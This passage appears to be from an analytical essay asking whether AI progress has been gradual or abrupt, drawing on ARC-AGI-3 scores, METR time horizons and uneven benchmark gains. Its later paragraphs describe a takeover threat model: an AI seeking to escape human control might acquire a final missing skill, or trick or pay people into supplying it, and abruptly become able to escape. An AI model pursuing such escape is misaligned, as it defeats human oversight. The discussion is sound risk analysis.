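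Newer perfect scores have the same problem. ARC Prize lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in mid-November, without naming a harness. It lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which matches that model's result on the provider's harness, not its 79% on the Standard harness. The 79% is therefore the best recent score to compare with the earlier ones.

The effect of the harness can support either side. A gradualist can say that models were better at these games before September than the Standard scores suggested, so the real improvement was smoother. An opponent can point out that a small change, letting Astra keep its reasoning, raised its score from 17.5% to 98% at a low level of reasoning effort. Before that change, the model was losing much of what it had worked out, which resembles the bottleneck in Pope's account of culture.

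### METR's time horizons

METR tests AI systems on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from other organisations are closer to four months.

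The next large step was fairly close to that trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled about 1.2 times, compared with 0.8 times on the faster trend. The two models' horizons are not perfectly comparable, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and some recent horizons fell by up to 20%.

Horizons are much less precise than such calculations suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. It also notes that the test covers only 14 samples. The model's horizon falls to 27 minutes when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

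This last figure is lower than it would be if the model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. In that case, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times as long. The model must have failed at some fairly short tasks while succeeding at some long ones, so the kind of task mattered as well as its length. A single horizon can therefore rise smoothly while models remain unreliable at some important tasks.

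METR's tasks have also become too easy. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Its measurements therefore cannot show whether time horizons jumped in the months when ARC-AGI-3 scores rose most. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists METR among the outside organisations that tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, but gives no time horizon.

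### What smooth trends are evidence of

Much of this record fits what gradualists predicted. Broad measures have stayed within months of their trends while training compute grew about fivefold a year. Even on ARC-AGI-3, the most abrupt case, four models from two companies filled the gap between failure and 79% in the five months after Claude Opus 4.8. A score of 30% was already public in July, before Astra arrived.

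New releases improve some abilities much more than others. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, while Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% ten weeks earlier. On a test of legal work, the best score by a Claude model rose from 6.4% to 7.2%. On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable 5.2 did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models. We would expect more even gains if each release had added a general ingredient of intelligence, as in Yudkowsky's picture of the step from chimpanzee to human. Yudkowsky could reply that no release has added that ingredient yet, and that robot control is a good example of a general system quickly improving at something far from its main purpose.

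A better answer from his side is that the evolution of humans' precursors looked smooth too. An observer who plotted the slow growth of hominin brains would have seen no sign of farming, cities or industry in the curve. On this view, a steady rise on Epoch's index is like a steady rise in brain size, and the claimed jump is in what minds can do in the world after they pass a certain point.

Gradualists can reply that brain size was a bad measure of what hominins could do, whereas benchmarks test what AI systems can do, and companies pay for the results. AI Impacts makes a related argument against the idea that AGI might "start high", with a new ability that is powerful when it first appears. If the ability were important enough to transform the economy, older and broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well. People would usually have been pursuing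 the same goal by other means, with some success.

That argument works well for useful abilities, but less well for an AI acting against the people in charge of it. As Ngo noted, people can fill the gaps in what a useful AI can do. If an AI has nine of the ten skills it needs to run a company alone, its owners can supply the tenth, so gaining that skill adds little to its sales. But an AI that wanted to escape human control might have nobody to supply the missing skill. Gaining the tenth skill could then take it from having almost no ability to escape to being able to escape. The change might be less abrupt if the AI could trick or pay people to fill the gap.

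The measurements described here cannot settle this, because they test models on tasks set by people and do not measure how much control a model could gain unaided. How much they should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a smooth record would be if a threshold exists. If it would be nearly as likely as on the gradual view, the record barely changes the odds, as with humanity's long record of progress. Someone who thinks a threshold would have been visible by now has much more reason to doubt that one exists, but would need to say where they had expected to find it.

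Smooth progress would not rule out a takeover either. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought the world could be taken over "without a step change in anything", though she considered this less likely. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the Epoch index took 29 months, but at 15 points a year it would take about 19 months.
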